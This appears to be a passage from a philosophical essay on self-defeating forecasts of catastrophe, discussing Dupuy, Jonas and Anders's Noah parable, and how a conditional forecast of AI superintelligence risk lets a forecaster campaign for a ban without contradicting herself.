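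Suppose that publishing a forecast of *q* changes the chance of catastrophe to 0.9 − 0.6*q*, because people take more precautions when the forecast is higher. A forecast of 90% would reduce the chance to 36%, while a forecast of 10% would leave it at 84%. Only a forecast of about 56% would be correct once published. A forecast of 100% would reduce the chance to 30%, so a published forecast of certain catastrophe would be wrong in this example. A forecast of certain catastrophe can be correct only if people's response to it makes no difference.

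In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas's remark that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Jonas thought it would be very unfair to mock the prophets afterwards because things had turned out well. Dupuy explains that a warning meant to prevent a disaster isn't strictly a prediction, since it describes what would happen without preventive measures. Similarly, radio traffic reports can keep drivers away from the busiest roads.

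But Dupuy doubts that people take such warnings seriously enough. He retells a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of being ignored, puts on mourning clothes for the people who will die in tomorrow's flood. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark "so that it may become false". According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), Dupuy argues that people don't act urgently on climate change because they believe some possible futures don't include the catastrophe. He wants them to see it as a fixed part of the future.

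This seems a risky way to motivate people. Dupuy acknowledges that nobody can prevent an event in a fixed future, and he accepts that his position is paradoxical. The carpenter helps because he thinks the ark could make Noah's prophecy false. Someone who believed the future was fixed might use the idle argument as an excuse not to help.

A conditional forecast avoids the problem. In the earlier example, a 95% risk if AI development continues and a 60% chance that governments fail to stop it gave an overall risk of 57%. If the forecaster's warning reduces that 60% to 20%, the overall risk falls to 19%. Her conditional forecast is still 95%, so she can campaign to stop development without contradicting it.

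If the campaign succeeds completely, though, nobody will test the forecast, and critics can say that the treaty was unnecessary. The forecast's condition also needs to specify the methods used to build superintelligence, because a warning might lead companies to build it more carefully, which could change the chance of catastrophe.

The original puzzle still applies to someone who thinks people will build superintelligence with present methods no matter what anyone does. She could try to delay it, but couldn't consistently campaign for a permanent ban in the hope that it would work.
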